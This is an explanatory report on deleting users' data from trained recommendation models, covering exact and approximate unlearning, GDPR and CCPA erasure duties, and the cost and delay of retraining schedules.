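# Exact and approximate machine unlearning in recommendation models under changing privacy requests

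## What does it mean to delete someone's data from a trained recommendation model?

A recommendation model uses past interactions to rank items for a user. The items may be films, shoes or news stories, and an interaction is one recorded event, such as a click, a rating or a purchase. An operator can easily delete the record of an interaction from a database, but removing its effect on the model is harder, because training has already used the record to make small changes to many of the numbers in the model, called parameters. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) notes that, in machine learning in general, removing a person's share of the training data does not change a model's parameters unless someone retrains the model.

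Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from an existing model. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015 in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. One of their motivating cases involved recommendations. A member of their lab lent a laptop to a friend, who searched Google for the television show "Jeopardy!", and news about the show kept appearing on the lab member's phone even after the search record was gone. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) mention more serious cases in *Netflix and Forget*, where old recommendations can remind people of a break-up, a miscarriage or a death.

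### How a recommendation model learns

A recommendation model is trained on a table with one row per user and one column per item. A filled cell holds a rating or, more often, only a record that the user interacted with the item. Nearly all cells are empty. Gowalla, one of the data sets used to test the model in *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020), has 29,858 users, 40,981 items and about a million interactions, so fewer than one cell in a thousand is filled. The model estimates which of a user's empty cells are likely to be filled next.

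Matrix factorisation, the classic method, gives every user and every item an embedding, which is a list of numbers (64 in the experiments of He and colleagues). An item's score for a user is the dot product of their embeddings, calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers represent. Training starts from random values and adjusts them, example by example, until the items that users chose get high scores. Users with similar histories tend to end up with similar embeddings, so the model can score user-item pairs that were not in the training data.

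The nudging needs a rule, and click data make the rule awkward, since they contain only positive evidence. An empty cell may mean that a user dislikes westerns, or that the user has never come across one. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, pointed out what happens if one trains a model to output 1 for full cells and 0 for empty ones: a model that fitted the table perfectly would give 0 to everything a user has not yet seen, and so could not rank those items at all. Their alternative, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, works with pairs. It assumes that a user prefers an item with an interaction to an item without one, and it models the probability that user u prefers item i to item j as

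σ(pᵤ·qᵢ − pᵤ·qⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

with pᵤ for the user's embedding and qᵢ and qⱼ for those of the items. Training raises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Leaving aside a term that keeps the numbers from growing too large, one training step on one pair does the following, with α for the step size and s for one minus the current probability:

- qᵢ becomes qᵢ + α·s·pᵤ
- qⱼ becomes qⱼ − α·s·pᵤ
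- pᵤ becomes pᵤ + α·s·(qᵢ − qⱼ)

Only the first two lines matter for deletion. Each time training processes a user's click, it moves the clicked item's embedding, which all users share, toward that user's embedding.

### One user's clicks in another user's list

In this example, three users and three films each have an embedding of two numbers. The table shows the clicks and the users' embeddings at some point in training.

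| | Thriller | Western | Musical | User embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | click | click | | (1, 0) |
| Ben | click | | | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Cleo | | | click | (0, 1) |

Ben has seen neither the western nor the musical, and the model has to rank one above the other. The training procedure draws one of Ana's pairs, "western over musical". Ana's two scores are equal at this point, so the probability and s are both 0.5. With a step size of 0.2, the western's embedding moves 0.1 towards Ana's and the musical's moves 0.1 away from it.

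| | Before Ana's step | After Ana's step |
|---|---|---|
| Western's embedding | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Musical's embedding | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| Ben's score for the western | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Ben's score for the musical | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The step changes the model's first recommendation for Ben from the musical to the western. Cleo's scores stay the same because her embedding has nothing in common with Ana's.

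Suppose Ana leaves and the operator deletes her row and embedding. Ben's list does not change, because his scores are products of his embedding with the films' embeddings, which still reflect the effect of Ana's data. At the scale of Gowalla, a model with 64 numbers per embedding has about 4.5 million numbers, and deleting one user's embedding removes 64 of them.

The operator also cannot undo the click by subtracting 0.1 at the end. Real training takes a very large number of steps, and every step after Ana's started from the positions her step had left. When the procedure next drew one of Ben's pairs, it moved his embedding by the difference between two film embeddings, which Ana's step had already shifted. The effect of one click thus passes from item to user and on to other items, mixing with the effects of everyone else's clicks.

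In graph models, one user's data can reach another user's embedding more directly. LightGCN, by He and colleagues, treats the table of interactions as a network linking users to items. Like matrix factorisation, it starts with an embedding for each user and item. It then computes a new embedding for each user as a weighted sum of the embeddings of that user's items, and does the same for each item with its users. It repeats this for a few layers and averages the layers. After two layers, Ben's embedding contains a portion of Ana's, because both clicked on the thriller. To calculate the size of that portion, He and colleagues divide one by the number of users who interacted with each shared item, add up the results, and divide the total by the product of the square roots of the two users' interaction counts. Ana's weight on Ben is therefore (1/2)/(√1·√2), or about 0.35.

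If Ana now asks the operator to forget only the click on the western, Ana's number of interactions drops from two to one, and the weight on Ben rises to 0.5. Ana's remaining click then has more influence on what Ben is offered. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) call this kind of effect spillover influence in *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function*. The training data shape a graph model's parameters and also define the network over which the model computes each prediction, so a deletion has to deal with both.

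### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

The forget set is the training data that a request asks to have removed. It can be a single click, everything one user ever did, or every interaction with one item. The rest of the training data is the retain set. Retraining from scratch means training a new model on the retain set alone, and researchers treat the result as the standard for successful unlearning. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls it the ground truth, and *Explain, Then Forget* (2026) calls it the "gold model". Residual influence is any effect the forget set still has on the model after unlearning.

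Retraining a model without a user's data may change its recommendations less than the user might expect. In *TRU*, Zhou, Tam and colleagues (2026) removed a group of users from a data set of clothing purchases, retrained two models in full, and counted how often the items those users had interacted with still appeared in top-20 lists. The count fell from 6,604 to 5,784 (12.4%) for one model and from 7,404 to 6,048 (18.3%) for the other. The items stayed visible because other people liked them too, and for most of them the deleted interactions had made up less than a tenth of the total. Zhou and colleagues regard the remaining exposure as a failure and add a penalty meant to push such items down the lists. By the standard of full retraining, however, it is not a failure, because the remaining exposure comes from the retain set, and a procedure that pushes the items lower than retraining would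 goes too far.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training starts from random embeddings and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Requiring a corrected model to match a retrained one number for number would therefore make no sense, and the usual definition instead compares the probabilities of producing each possible model. This definition comes from *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019), a study prompted in part by an email from UK Biobank, a large medical database, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data.

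Write D for the full training data, F for the forget set, R for the retain set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

P(U(A(D), F, R) ∈ T) = P(A(R) ∈ T).

T can be any set of models, such as all those that put the western at the top of Ben's list. If retraining without Ana's data produces such a model in 20% of runs, exact unlearning must also produce one in 20% of runs. Cao and Yang used a weaker definition in 2015, which counted unlearning as complete if its result matched any model that retraining could have produced. A procedure that always picked whichever of those models was closest to the old one would meet their definition but not the later one. It should fail, because its choice could still depend on what Ana had clicked.

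Every training procedure has at least one exact unlearning procedure, which is to retrain the model without the deleted data. Ginart and colleagues therefore concluded that the difficulty of deletion is computational. They also distinguished deletion from privacy by pointing out that an algorithm that printed its whole data set unencrypted could satisfy the definition of deletion, as long as it left out the deleted records after a deletion.

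The definition also depends on the training procedure A. Some exact methods first change A, for example by splitting the data into shards and training a submodel on each, so they are exact relative to retraining with the changed procedure. This change may reduce recommendation quality even before the first deletion request.

Approximate unlearning corrects the trained model so that it comes close to the retrained one, and the most common way to make "close" precise borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation may reveal about any single record. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced a version of it, and benchmark papers still use a similar one, among them Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026), in *ERASE*. A procedure is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every T, both of these hold:

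P(A(R) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(U(A(D), F, R) ∈ T) + δ

P(U(A(D), F, R) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(R) ∈ T) + δ

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is the amount of probability by which that limit may be exceeded. When both are zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and retraining puts the western first for Ben in 20% of runs, the corrected model must do so in about 17% to 23% of runs.

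The two numbers also limit how reliably an examiner can tell whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining, however much computing power the examiner has. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses this interpretation to judge entries in a public competition. If the examiner mistakes unlearned models for retrained ones as often as the reverse, each error rate must be at least 47% at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, close to the 50% expected from guessing. At ε = 3, the minimum is below 5%, so the guarantee is very weak.

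Guarantees stated in terms of ε and δ differ in what they cover. The definition in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* has to hold for every data set and every record that might be removed from it. Triantafillou and colleagues fix one data set and one forget set, which suits a competition but doesn't cover future deletion requests. They also note that for most approximate methods, nobody knows ε and δ from theory. Approximate methods that do have a proved limit are called certified unlearning. With the others, one has to test the model for remaining influence from the deleted data, which is itself a hard problem.

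### Three aims and how researchers score them

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendation Unlearning*, set three objectives: a provable guarantee that the deleted data no longer influence the parameters, speed, and recommendations about as good as those of a retrained model. They describe their paper as the first on unlearning for recommendation, but that could only be true of models with learned embeddings. Cao and Yang had already applied their method to LensKit, an open-source recommender that uses similarities between items. Deleting data with it took 45 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 56 seconds for retraining. Later papers repeat the three objectives with small changes of wording, usually as completeness, efficiency and utility.

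Speed, recommendation quality and complete removal of the data are each easy to achieve alone. Returning the old model unchanged is quick and preserves quality, but removes nothing. Replacing it with a new model with random embeddings is just as quick and leaves no trace of Ana's data, but the recommendations are useless. Retraining without her data removes it and maintains quality, but takes too much computation.

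Completeness is how close the corrected model comes to the retrained one, and Li and colleagues distinguish four ways of judging it. Some authors accept only a procedure that retrains the model. Others compare parameters, compare behaviour, or ask whether an attacker could recover the deleted data. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. *Explain, Then Forget* describes methods that adjust a model's output without changing its parameters. Such a model may behave like a retrained one while everything it learned from Ana is still stored in its parameters. A retrained model will not necessarily do badly on the forget set, though authors who compare behaviour often assume that the corrected model should. If people like Ana still watch westerns, the retrained model will predict some of her deleted clicks correctly without ever having seen them.

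Utility is how good the recommendations are for the remaining users. To measure it, researchers hide some of each user's interactions during training and check whether the model ranks the hidden items near the top. Recall@k is the share of a user's hidden items that appear among the first k recommendations. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes position into account. A hidden item at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to a total, and NDCG@k is that total divided by the highest total possible. If Ben has two hidden films and the top three recommendations contain one of them, in second place, recall@3 is 1/2 and NDCG@3 is 0.63/1.63, or about 0.39. Scores on real data are much lower because the model has to pick from tens of thousands of items. LightGCN reached a recall@20 of 0.183 on Gowalla, so a loss of 0.01 there is more than 5% of its score.

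Efficiency is the time and computation that a request takes compared with retraining. The required speedup is partly a matter of convention. The competition that Triantafillou and colleagues describe cut off any method that needed more than roughly a fifth of the retraining time, whereas Lubitzsch and colleagues want a reduction of at least a thousandfold for live recommendation services.

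## What do deletion requests ask for, and how soon must they be met?

How quickly an operator must correct a model depends on who asks and why. Someone who closes an account wants all their data forgotten, while someone who lent a tablet to a nephew may only want the model to forget one cartoon he watched. *Multi-Modal Recommendation Unlearning for Legal, Licensing, and Modality Constraints* (Sinha, Mandal and Kankanhalli) lists five kinds of request, including a record company's withdrawal of its songs. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Lubitzsch, Ovcharenko and colleagues, 2025) describes others, such as a request to forget one sensitive category of purchases. The table gives the main kinds.

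| Request | Example | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account | A user leaves a film service | Everything the user did there |
| Single interaction | A user removes one watched film | One record |
| Sensitive category | A person with an alcohol addiction wants a shop to forget past purchases of alcohol | That person's interactions with one group of items |
| Withdrawn consent | A user no longer agrees to personalisation | Every interaction the operator used on the basis of that consent |
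| Withdrawn items | Universal Music Group takes its library off TikTok | All users' interactions with those items |
| Spam | A security team finds accounts that clicked to promote a product | Everything those accounts did |

When a user leaves, the operator can delete the user's embedding. In the alcohol example the customer stays, so the shop has to keep an embedding but change it to reflect the bread and nappies and not the gin. Someone also has to decide whether the category includes tonic water and cocktail glasses. Even a retrained model may go on recommending gin, so Lubitzsch and colleagues count how many such customers still get a sensitive recommendation and compare that number with a retrained model's, not with zero. A customer who never wants to see gin again needs a filter on the recommendations as well as a deletion.

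When users withdraw consent, a company may have to remove their records from the training data while keeping them in its database. A shop may have to keep Ana's invoices for the tax authorities, but if it used her purchases for recommendations only because she had agreed to that, it must stop when she withdraws consent. Her purchase records then belong to the forget set even though they stay on the company's disks.

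### Legal deadlines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data. Article 17, headed *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges the organisation to do this "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators sit together, reviewed how organisations apply the right, and the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists the grounds:

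- The organisation no longer needs the data.
- The person has withdrawn consent, and there is no other legal basis.
- The person has successfully objected to the processing.
- The organisation processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

An organisation may refuse a deletion request for any of five reasons, such as a legal duty to keep the data or the need to defend a legal claim, but not because deletion would be expensive.

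Article 17 covers any personal data about the person who asks, so a request can concern a single click. Closing an account does not count as erasure. A few regulators found organisations that let users delete a profile or an app but kept the data internally, believing they had complied.

Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so if the shop trained its model while Ana still consented, that training remains lawful. She can still ask for erasure if "there is no other lawful basis" for processing the data, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

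Article 12(3) gives the organisation one month to tell the person what it has done about an erasure request. That month is often quoted as the deadline for the erasure itself. The organisation can take up to two more months to reply if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the person about the extension within the first month. The erasure must happen "without undue delay", and the meaning of that phrase is unsettled for data that are hard to reach.

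Back-ups are the best-documented example. Half of the regulators in the EDPB's review raised concerns about them, because many organisations had no specific procedure and some waited for a new back-up to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up is not always advisable. When it isn't, the EDPB expects the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and reapply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores. The EDPB may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for back-ups.

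Team leaders at European companies told Lubitzsch and colleagues that deletions reach their models only through weekly or monthly retraining. A weekly schedule is well within the one-month limit. Under a monthly schedule, a request that arrives just after training starts can wait slightly longer than a month.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives a business 45 days to respond to a verified deletion request, and another 45 if it notifies the consumer. Consumers can ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them. Papers on unlearning, including the survey by Li and colleagues, often also cite California's Delete Act of 2023. That law covers data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so it normally doesn't apply to a shop that trains a model on its own customers' clicks.

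| Rule | What the organisation must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17 | Erase the data | No "undue delay" |
| GDPR, Article 12(3) | Tell the person what it has done | One month, plus up to two |
| CCPA | Respond to a verified deletion request | 45 days, plus up to 45 |
| Delete Act | Collect requests from a state website and delete the data (brokers only) | At least every 45 days, since August 2026 |

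Data protection law sets no deadline for removing a withdrawn music catalogue or spam. The licence contract fixes the date for the catalogue, and operators want to remove spam quickly for their own benefit.

### Does the duty reach a model's parameters?

These deadlines would be easy to meet if they applied only to stored records. Whether European law also requires an operator to change a trained model depends first on whether the model contains personal data, and regulators have disagreed about that. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, and that the right to erasure therefore covers a system's inputs and outputs but not the model itself.

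The EDPB took a different position that December, after the Irish regulator asked whether models trained on personal data are always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that they are not always anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. According to the opinion, someone may be able to extract that information even though the parameters look nothing like the original records.

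A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it by querying the model. Regulators decide this case by case and must consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. If the model is anonymous and running it involves no other personal data, the GDPR does not apply to it.

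The opinion is about AI models in general. Applied to a recommendation model, its test seems to have different results for different parameters. Ana's embedding is almost certainly personal data, because the operator stores it under her account and uses it to predict what she likes. The western's embedding, which her click shifted by 0.1, is less clear. If thousands of other clicks shifted it too, recovering Ana's click from it may be impossible in practice. If only Ana and one other person ever watched the film, its embedding could reveal a good deal about both of them.

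The EDPB's test therefore differs from the technical definitions of unlearning. Exact unlearning removes all influence of the forget set, even influence that no one could trace to a person, whereas the EDPB asks only whether someone could recover information about a person. On this reading, a corrected model with some residual influence might lawfully stay in use if nobody could reasonably use that influence to learn about Ana.

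*Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (Shrishak, 2025) is stricter. This expert report, which the EDPB commissioned but which does not represent its official position, argues that erasure involves deleting both the training data and "the influence of the specific data points in the trained model". That comes close to making retraining the legal standard as well as the technical one.

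The EDPB's opinion is more specific about models that a company trained unlawfully. A regulator may order the company to erase the data it used unlawfully or, if that is impossible, the whole data set, the model or both. The regulator must weigh the gravity of the breach, the risk to people and the technical and financial feasibility of the measure. It may also consider what the company can do to repair the damage, such as retraining. These are powers to correct a breach, so they do not determine what Ana can demand after a shop has used her data lawfully.

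The board has added little on this point since. The plans it presented in April 2025 included guidelines on web scraping and on how data protection law fits with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, but none on unlearning (EDPB, 2025). Its 2026 review of erasure lists seven recurring problems, and trained models are not among them.

California's legislature addressed the question more directly by amending the CCPA. Since January 2025, the act has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. A recommendation model with an embedding for every customer may well qualify. The amendment does not specify how a business should delete information held in that form.

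The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy entire models as a remedy for misconduct. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had promised to delete the pictures of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. A 2021 settlement required it to delete those pictures and the facial recognition models it had developed using its users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Both orders bind only the companies concerned. They give users no general right to have a model corrected, and do not allow the companies to use unlearning instead of destroying their models.

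### Must the operator retrain, or is an approximate correction enough?

People who agree that the duty to erase data extends to the model still disagree about what the operator must do. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two positions. Juliussen and colleagues argue that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee, and that people can therefore demand it under Article 17. The French regulator, CNIL, holds that retraining is very expensive and that an operator may in principle reject the request.

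Even if the law does require a guarantee, full retraining is not the only way to provide one. Juliussen and co-authors overlook other methods with guarantees, such as training a separate model on each shard of the data and retraining only the affected model. Shrishak also points out that recommenders based on nearest neighbours, which look for similar users or items, are well suited to exact deletion.

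CNIL's argument fits poorly with Article 17, which does not list cost among its exceptions. The article does mention cost elsewhere, when it requires an organisation that has made data public to inform others who are using them. Cost is also a weaker excuse for an operator that already retrains its recommendation model every week. The operator can leave Ana's data out of the next run at almost no extra cost, so the dispute is about the days between her request and that run.

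CNIL suggests that operators may also have grounds to refuse a request because they generally cannot identify a particular person within a model, except in rare cases where the parameters encode the data explicitly. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad interpretation of this ground could become a "dangerous loophole". It should be of little use to the operator of a recommendation model that has a separate embedding for each account, at least for that embedding. Graßhoff and colleagues also consider it unclear how far an operator can refuse because unlearning would damage the model's performance.

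No regulator in Europe or the United States is known to have said that approximate unlearning satisfies a deletion request. The EDPB mentions unlearning only as a possible safeguard for operators that rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent. These operators must show that people's rights do not outweigh their own interest. They can strengthen their case by letting people report personal data that the model has memorised and by assessing unlearning techniques in response, but the EDPB does not say that those techniques fulfil Article 17.

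Shrishak is sceptical of approximate methods because they lack strong guarantees. Training on two data sets that share no records can produce models with similar parameters, so similarity to a retrained model does not prove that the deleted data's influence is gone. Certified unlearning partly addresses this objection, but an operator would still need to know which values of ε and δ a regulator would accept, and the EDPB's opinion does not specify any.

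Shrishak describes a compromise in which the operator deletes the stored records when a request arrives but keeps using a model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect it. Once enough requests have accumulated, the operator deletes the model and trains a new one. This would suit an operator with frequent small requests, though the deleted records still have some influence on the model until the next retraining.

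In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a related rule in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. An AI developer that finds especially sensitive data, such as health data, in its training data or model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to prevent the model from using the data in its outputs and stop others from accessing it. The rule would not cover ordinary clicks and purchases.

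Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, ask how unlearning could help companies comply with the AI Act, and leave the GDPR aside. They identify six uses, including improving accuracy and removing the effects of poisoned data. They argue that researchers and lawmakers must resolve open technical and legal questions before unlearning can fully serve these uses. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for targeting job advertisements but not ordinary film recommenders.

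Their analysis shows why a method can satisfy one law but not another. If a company removes mislabelled data to make a high-risk system more accurate, it must raise accuracy to an appropriate level, but it does not have to prove that no trace of the deleted data remains. An approximate method could meet that requirement without providing any evidence that it has erased Ana's data. Marino and colleagues also leave open whether a company that corrects a faulty data set must remove its effect from models already trained on it. They compare this with the unresolved question about models trained on data that violate the GDPR.

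### How many requests arrive?

Published figures are a poor guide to how many erasure requests recommendation services receive. Most of the 764 organisations that answered the EDPB's questionnaire had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% had received fewer than ten a year. However, 431 of the answers came from the public sector, about half of them from local authorities, and customers seem more willing to ask for erasure than people dealing with public services. The survey's highest category is "more than 500" requests a year, so a medium-sized shop and a global platform could fall into the same category.

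California's privacy regulations require businesses that handle the personal information of at least ten million consumers in a year to publish how many deletion requests they received. The businesses do not have to report which requests affected a recommendation model, or whether people wanted to delete one interaction or all their data.

The size of a service gives a rough idea of how many deletion requests to expect. Bol, a European online shop, has more than 13 million users, and its recommender draws on 2.3 billion interactions. Some benchmarks delete 5% of the data at once, which at Bol would mean the data of about 650,000 users. Lubitzsch and colleagues, in their 2025 proposal, consider such a request unrealistic and expect many small ones instead. If, for illustration, one Bol customer in a thousand asked for complete erasure each year, the company would receive about 250 requests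 a week, from 0.002% of its users. At the average of 177 interactions per user, those requests would cover about 44,000 interactions. Requests to remove single items could be far more frequent if the service offers a button for them, but a user who presses it may only want a tidier history.

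## What does retraining from scratch cost, and when is it enough?

For the ERASE benchmark, Lubitzsch and colleagues interviewed team leaders at European companies whose recommenders have millions of users. These companies already rely on weekly or monthly retraining to delete people's data from their models, and one run can take up to a day. The team leaders were not sure that existing unlearning methods would be efficient enough to replace retraining.

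Published schedules look similar. Amazon Personalize is a recommendation service that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells to other companies. According to AWS's *Maintaining recommendation relevance*, the service retrains its recommenders every seven days and builds "entirely new models" from all the data then in the customer's data sets. If a shop removes Ana's records before the run, the new models never learn from them. The automatic updates between runs add new items but do not learn from users' behaviour. AWS's *Features and benefits* recommends a full retraining every one to five days for typical services. In their 2025 proposal, Lubitzsch and colleagues cite a monthly schedule at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. They attribute the weekly schedule to Amazon Prime, but the documentation they cite is for Personalize.

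### The cost of one run

Retraining on the data sets that researchers use takes little computing time. In *Try Before You Evolve* (2026), retraining SASRec, which predicts a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones, typically took 11 minutes on a public data set called Office, using one modest graphics processor (GPU). Lubitzsch and colleagues needed about 50 minutes on a more powerful GPU to retrain a model of grocery baskets from 19,435 customers. In *Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (2021), the food delivery company reported that training a small commercial model on 30 days of data took three hours on a rented machine at $12 an hour, or $36 a run.

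Retraining the largest models takes far more computation. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trains its advertising models. A new model first trains on many months of past data, which takes a couple of days on 64 to 256 of Google's own AI chips. After that, it trains only on new data as they arrive, using one to four chips. Retraining from scratch therefore uses about as much chip time as four months of these updates.

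Every run also has a fixed startup time. In *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed a job on 128 GPUs at Meta. Scheduling, setup and compilation took 51 of the job's 151.5 minutes before they improved the system. An operator that retrains more often, on less data each time, still goes through this startup in every run.

A large service also has more than one model to retrain. *Lightweight Ranking Heads* (Girija, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes recommendation at YouTube, where training a large ranking model from scratch can take days to weeks and a single stage may have hundreds of experimental versions running in parallel. If the operator retrains only the main version, the deleted data still influence what some users see. The order of retraining also matters, because later stages learn from the logged predictions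 of earlier ones. If Ana's clicks shaped those predictions, a later-stage model retrained on the old logs can still learn from the effects of her clicks.

### How long a request waits, and what it costs

The cost per request and the waiting time both depend on the retraining schedule. Let C be the cost of one run, L its length in days, T the number of days between the starts of consecutive runs, and r the number of requests per day. Each run covers the rT requests that arrived since the previous one started, so the cost per request is C/(rT). If requests arrive evenly, a request waits T/2 on average for the next run to start and then L for it to finish. The mean wait is therefore T/2 + L, and the longest is T + L.

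For a run that takes one day, with 1,000 requests a day:

| A run starts | Mean wait | Longest wait | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1.5 days | 2 days | 1,000 |
| Every 7 days | 4.5 days | 8 days | 7,000 |
| Every 30 days | 16 days | 31 days | 30,000 |

Against a one-month deadline, the weekly schedule leaves about three weeks to spare, while the 30-day schedule can miss it by a day.

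These figures assume that the operator deploys every new model, but some operators check its quality first. In *Trinity* (2026), a new model replaces the old one only if it ranks items better and its click predictions stay about as accurate. If an operator applied this rule to scheduled retraining and rejected one run, the longest wait would rise to 2T + L, which is 15 days on the weekly schedule and 61 on the 30-day one. Requiring improvement is also poorly suited to deletion, because there is no reason to expect a model to improve when it loses good data.

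Retraining for every request is impractical at this volume. With 1,000 requests a day, the operator would have to start a one-day run every 86 seconds and keep 1,000 going at once. At Grubhub's price of $36 per run, that would cost $36,000 a day, and each request would still wait a day for its run to finish. A single weekly run would cover 7,000 requests for $36, or about half a cent each. An organisation that gets fewer than ten requests a year, like most of those in the EDPB's survey, could easily retrain for each one if a run took 11 minutes.

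Retraining once for a batch of requests can even take less computation than unlearning. In the grocery experiment, the quickest unlearning method needed about six seconds per customer. Handling one after another roughly 1,000 requests to forget alcohol purchases took about an hour and three quarters, twice as long as one retraining. The advantage of unlearning was a much shorter wait for each customer.

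C/(rT) also overstates the cost of deletion for an operator that would retrain anyway. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the schedule as a balance between the cost of retraining and the cost of an ageing model's mistakes. If monthly runs achieve that balance, switching to weekly runs to delete data sooner means paying for about three extra runs a month, and it cuts the mean wait from 16 days to 4.5.

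### Why continuing from the old parameters is different

Operators often save time with a warm start, which loads the old model's parameters and trains them further, usually on recent data, instead of training from random values (a cold start). *LiRank* (2024) reports that warm starts cut training time by 96% when updating two LinkedIn models. *On the Practice of Scaling Search Conversion Rate Prediction* (Pak, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes enlarging a model that ranks search results at the online shop Coupang. The larger model would have taken 264% longer to train with cold starts, but took only 36% longer with warm starts.

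Deleting Ana's records and then running a warm start on the retain set does not count as exact unlearning. No new training step uses her data, but training begins from the old parameters, which already reflect it.

In the earlier example, Ana's click moved the western's embedding by 0.1. Suppose that each later training step involving the western removes 1% of whatever remains of that shift. After 100 such steps the shift is still 0.037, and after 500 it is below 0.001. A popular film gets those steps quickly, but an obscure one may not. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* that a training step changes only the embeddings of the users, items and other features in its batch of examples. In their data, a tenth of the embeddings accounted for about 94% of the use. A deleted click's influence would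 therefore tend to last longest in the embeddings of obscure items, which other people's clicks rarely update.

More training would not necessarily solve this. The example assumes that the warm-started and retrained models would converge to the same values. Matrix factorisation has many equally good solutions, because applying the same rotation to all the user and item embeddings leaves every score unchanged. The old parameters help determine which solution the warm-started model reaches. A checkpoint, the saved state from which training resumes, can also carry the deleted data's influence. Ding and colleagues note that it generally contains the optimiser's state along with the parameters. For Adam, a widely used optimiser, that state includes running averages of past gradients, some of which came from the deleted data.

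Pak and colleagues found that their warm-started model performed as well as one trained from scratch. This result supports the model's utility but is not evidence of deletion, because two models can rank items equally well with quite different parameters. The researchers still retrain their base model periodically, partly to prevent "cumulative drift".

### Production models that rarely start afresh

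Many large production models are warm-started repeatedly, so each round of training continues from the existing weights. Once a Google advertising model has trained on the historical data up to the present, it normally trains on each new event only once. If Google then deleted an old click from storage, the model would not change, because training would not revisit that record. Retraining from scratch every week would remove the click's influence, but it would take about 18 times as much chip time as a week of training on new events.

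Companies differ in how often they retrain a model from scratch. LinkedIn's system for recommending job advertisements, described in *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (2021), made 16 updates, each on the latest six hours of data, and then retrained from scratch on the past 14 days. This short window helped with deletion because clicks older than two weeks dropped out of the training data at the next full retraining, even if nobody had asked for their removal. Data influences Pinterest's advertising models for longer. *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training in Pinterest Ads* (2025) describes one long run on 110 days of data, followed by continual training on single days. *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) also describes one run from scratch, followed by daily updates that load the last saved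 parameters.

In the system that Yu and colleagues designed with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the machines that serve recommendations continually adjust the model and copy a full set of parameters from the training machines every hour. The copied parameters keep any influence of deleted data because the model has not been retrained from scratch. Yu and colleagues expect full retraining only when something fundamental changes, such as the model's architecture. The T in the cost model therefore has no fixed value for a system like this, so nobody can promise Ana a date.

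Netflix periodically trains *GenPage*, a model that composes its homepage, on a long stretch of history and updates it daily (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Each daily update mixes the latest data with a sample of older data so that the model retains what it learned before, which is the opposite of deletion's aim. The operator of such a system must also remove deleted records from the older data, or it may train on them again.

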